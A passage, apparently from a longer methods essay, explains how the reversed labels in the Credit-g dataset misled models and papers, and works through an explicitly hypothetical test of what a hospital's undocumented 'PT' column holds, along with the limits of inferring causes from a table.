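Under the corrected meanings, customers with more money in their checking accounts repaid more reliably. The old meanings label the most reliable group, who had the highest balances, as having no checking account. A model that learned the old meanings would therefore treat having no checking account as a sign of good credit, and it could easily produce an explanation, perhaps that such customers have an account at a larger bank. If it applied the same idea to another bank's correctly labelled data, it would favour the wrong applicants.

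Other columns have similar problems. *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* (2022), a survey of such data, points out that the old table reverses the codes for foreign workers, so fewer than 5% of the borrowers appear to be German. Each customer's sex can't be recovered, because single men share a code with women who are or have been married, even though the old table seems to reveal it. A model that used the old table to test whether the bank treated women fairly would compare the wrong groups.

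The errors still appear in papers published after the correction. *A survey on datasets for fairness-aware machine learning* (2021) lists sex, with the values male and female, as a protected attribute in these data. A language model prompt printed in *Improving LLM Group Fairness on Tabular Data via In-Context Learning* (2024) includes the claim that "no checking" status "surprisingly" tends to go with good credit. In *XALIGN* (2026), a study of ways to display explanations, "no checking account" counts strongly against a bad credit rating, almost certainly because of the old labels.

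The mistake persisted partly because it doesn't affect accuracy. A predictive program learns that A14 is associated with repayment whatever A14 means, so neither a good score nor a validation test like CAAFE's can reveal the error. SHAP values can't either, since they correctly show that the code lowers the predicted risk. The implausible pattern was a clue, but someone still had to compare the codes with older German sources to establish what they meant.

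This is the Credit-g dataset, which several of the experiments described earlier used. Any that kept the old labels would have penalized a model for sensibly predicting that customers without an account were riskier. The wrong labels may therefore explain some of the weak results on that table.

### Working through the PT column

The following procedure combines the supports. No study has tested it, and the results given here are invented. Suppose the hospital sends its full table of 2,000 stays, still without a data dictionary.

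The analyst lists the candidate meanings, writes down what each one predicts, and then checks those predictions against the new values. The predictions come first because it is easy to adjust them after seeing the values. A prediction is useful only if it distinguishes between the candidates. For example, "all values are positive numbers" would fit both a clotting time and a triage score.

| Candidate meaning | Prediction | Result | Decision |
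|---|---|---|---|
| Part-time status | Two different values | 214 different values | Reject |
| Priority Triage score from 0 to 15 | No value above 15 | 5% of values are above 15 | Reject |
| Hours of physical therapy during the stay | Some zeros, and more hours in longer stays | No zeros; the median is 11.4 for one-day stays and 11.6 for stays over 20 days | Reject |
| Prothrombin time in seconds | Mostly 9 to 15, with a few much higher values | 94% are from 9 to 15; the highest is 68.2 | Keep |

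The lack of zeros is weak evidence against physical therapy, since the hospital might have exported only the patients who received it. The one-day stays are much stronger evidence, because hardly anyone gets 11 hours of therapy in a day. With only the original four rows, neither test would have been possible.

The procedure can reject only the meanings on the list. Haemoglobin, measured in grams per decilitre, would have fitted the first four values just as well, but nobody would list it as a meaning of "PT". If an export script had swapped two headings, a list based on the column's name would have left out the correct meaning. In this column, the highest value, 68, also rules out haemoglobin, because no patient has a level near that.

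It is still unclear which result the hospital's column holds. Patients often have several clotting tests during a stay, and the column could hold the first result, the last or the highest. The values would look much the same, but the difference matters for predicting bleeding, because a test taken after the bleeding began can't help predict it. A well-supported description would therefore read: "This is probably prothrombin time in seconds. 94% of values lie between 9 and 15, and the values hardly vary with length of stay. The column has no documentation, and the time of measurement is unknown."

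### What the table cannot settle

Some facts may be impossible to infer from a table's cells, such as the time of the blood test, the purpose of a marketing campaign, what a clerk meant by a code, or whether the data dictionary is right. More rows or better code won't supply these facts, so a model has to find another source, ask, or state that it doesn't know.

Claims about causes are the hardest to settle, because checks inside the table can seem to confirm a false one. Suppose the hospital adds a column showing which patients received vitamin K, and those patients have a median PT of 19 seconds, compared with 11 for the others. The difference is real, and a program would find it every time. But it exists because doctors give vitamin K, which helps blood clot, to patients whose blood already clots too slowly. A model might wrongly conclude from the difference that vitamin K slows clotting.

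Someone with medical knowledge can catch this mistake because the effect of vitamin K is well known. For a new drug, nobody would know in advance which explanation was right, and both would predict the same rows. Comparing each patient's PT before and after the treatment would help, but some patients would have improved without it. The most reliable way to find out is to assign the drug at random and compare the patients who received it with those who didn't.

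The cause of a single abnormal value is even harder to establish. Even if the patient with a PT of 31.0 takes warfarin, a doctor would repeat the blood test and order liver tests. Until the results arrive, the most a model can justifiably output is "possibly warfarin".
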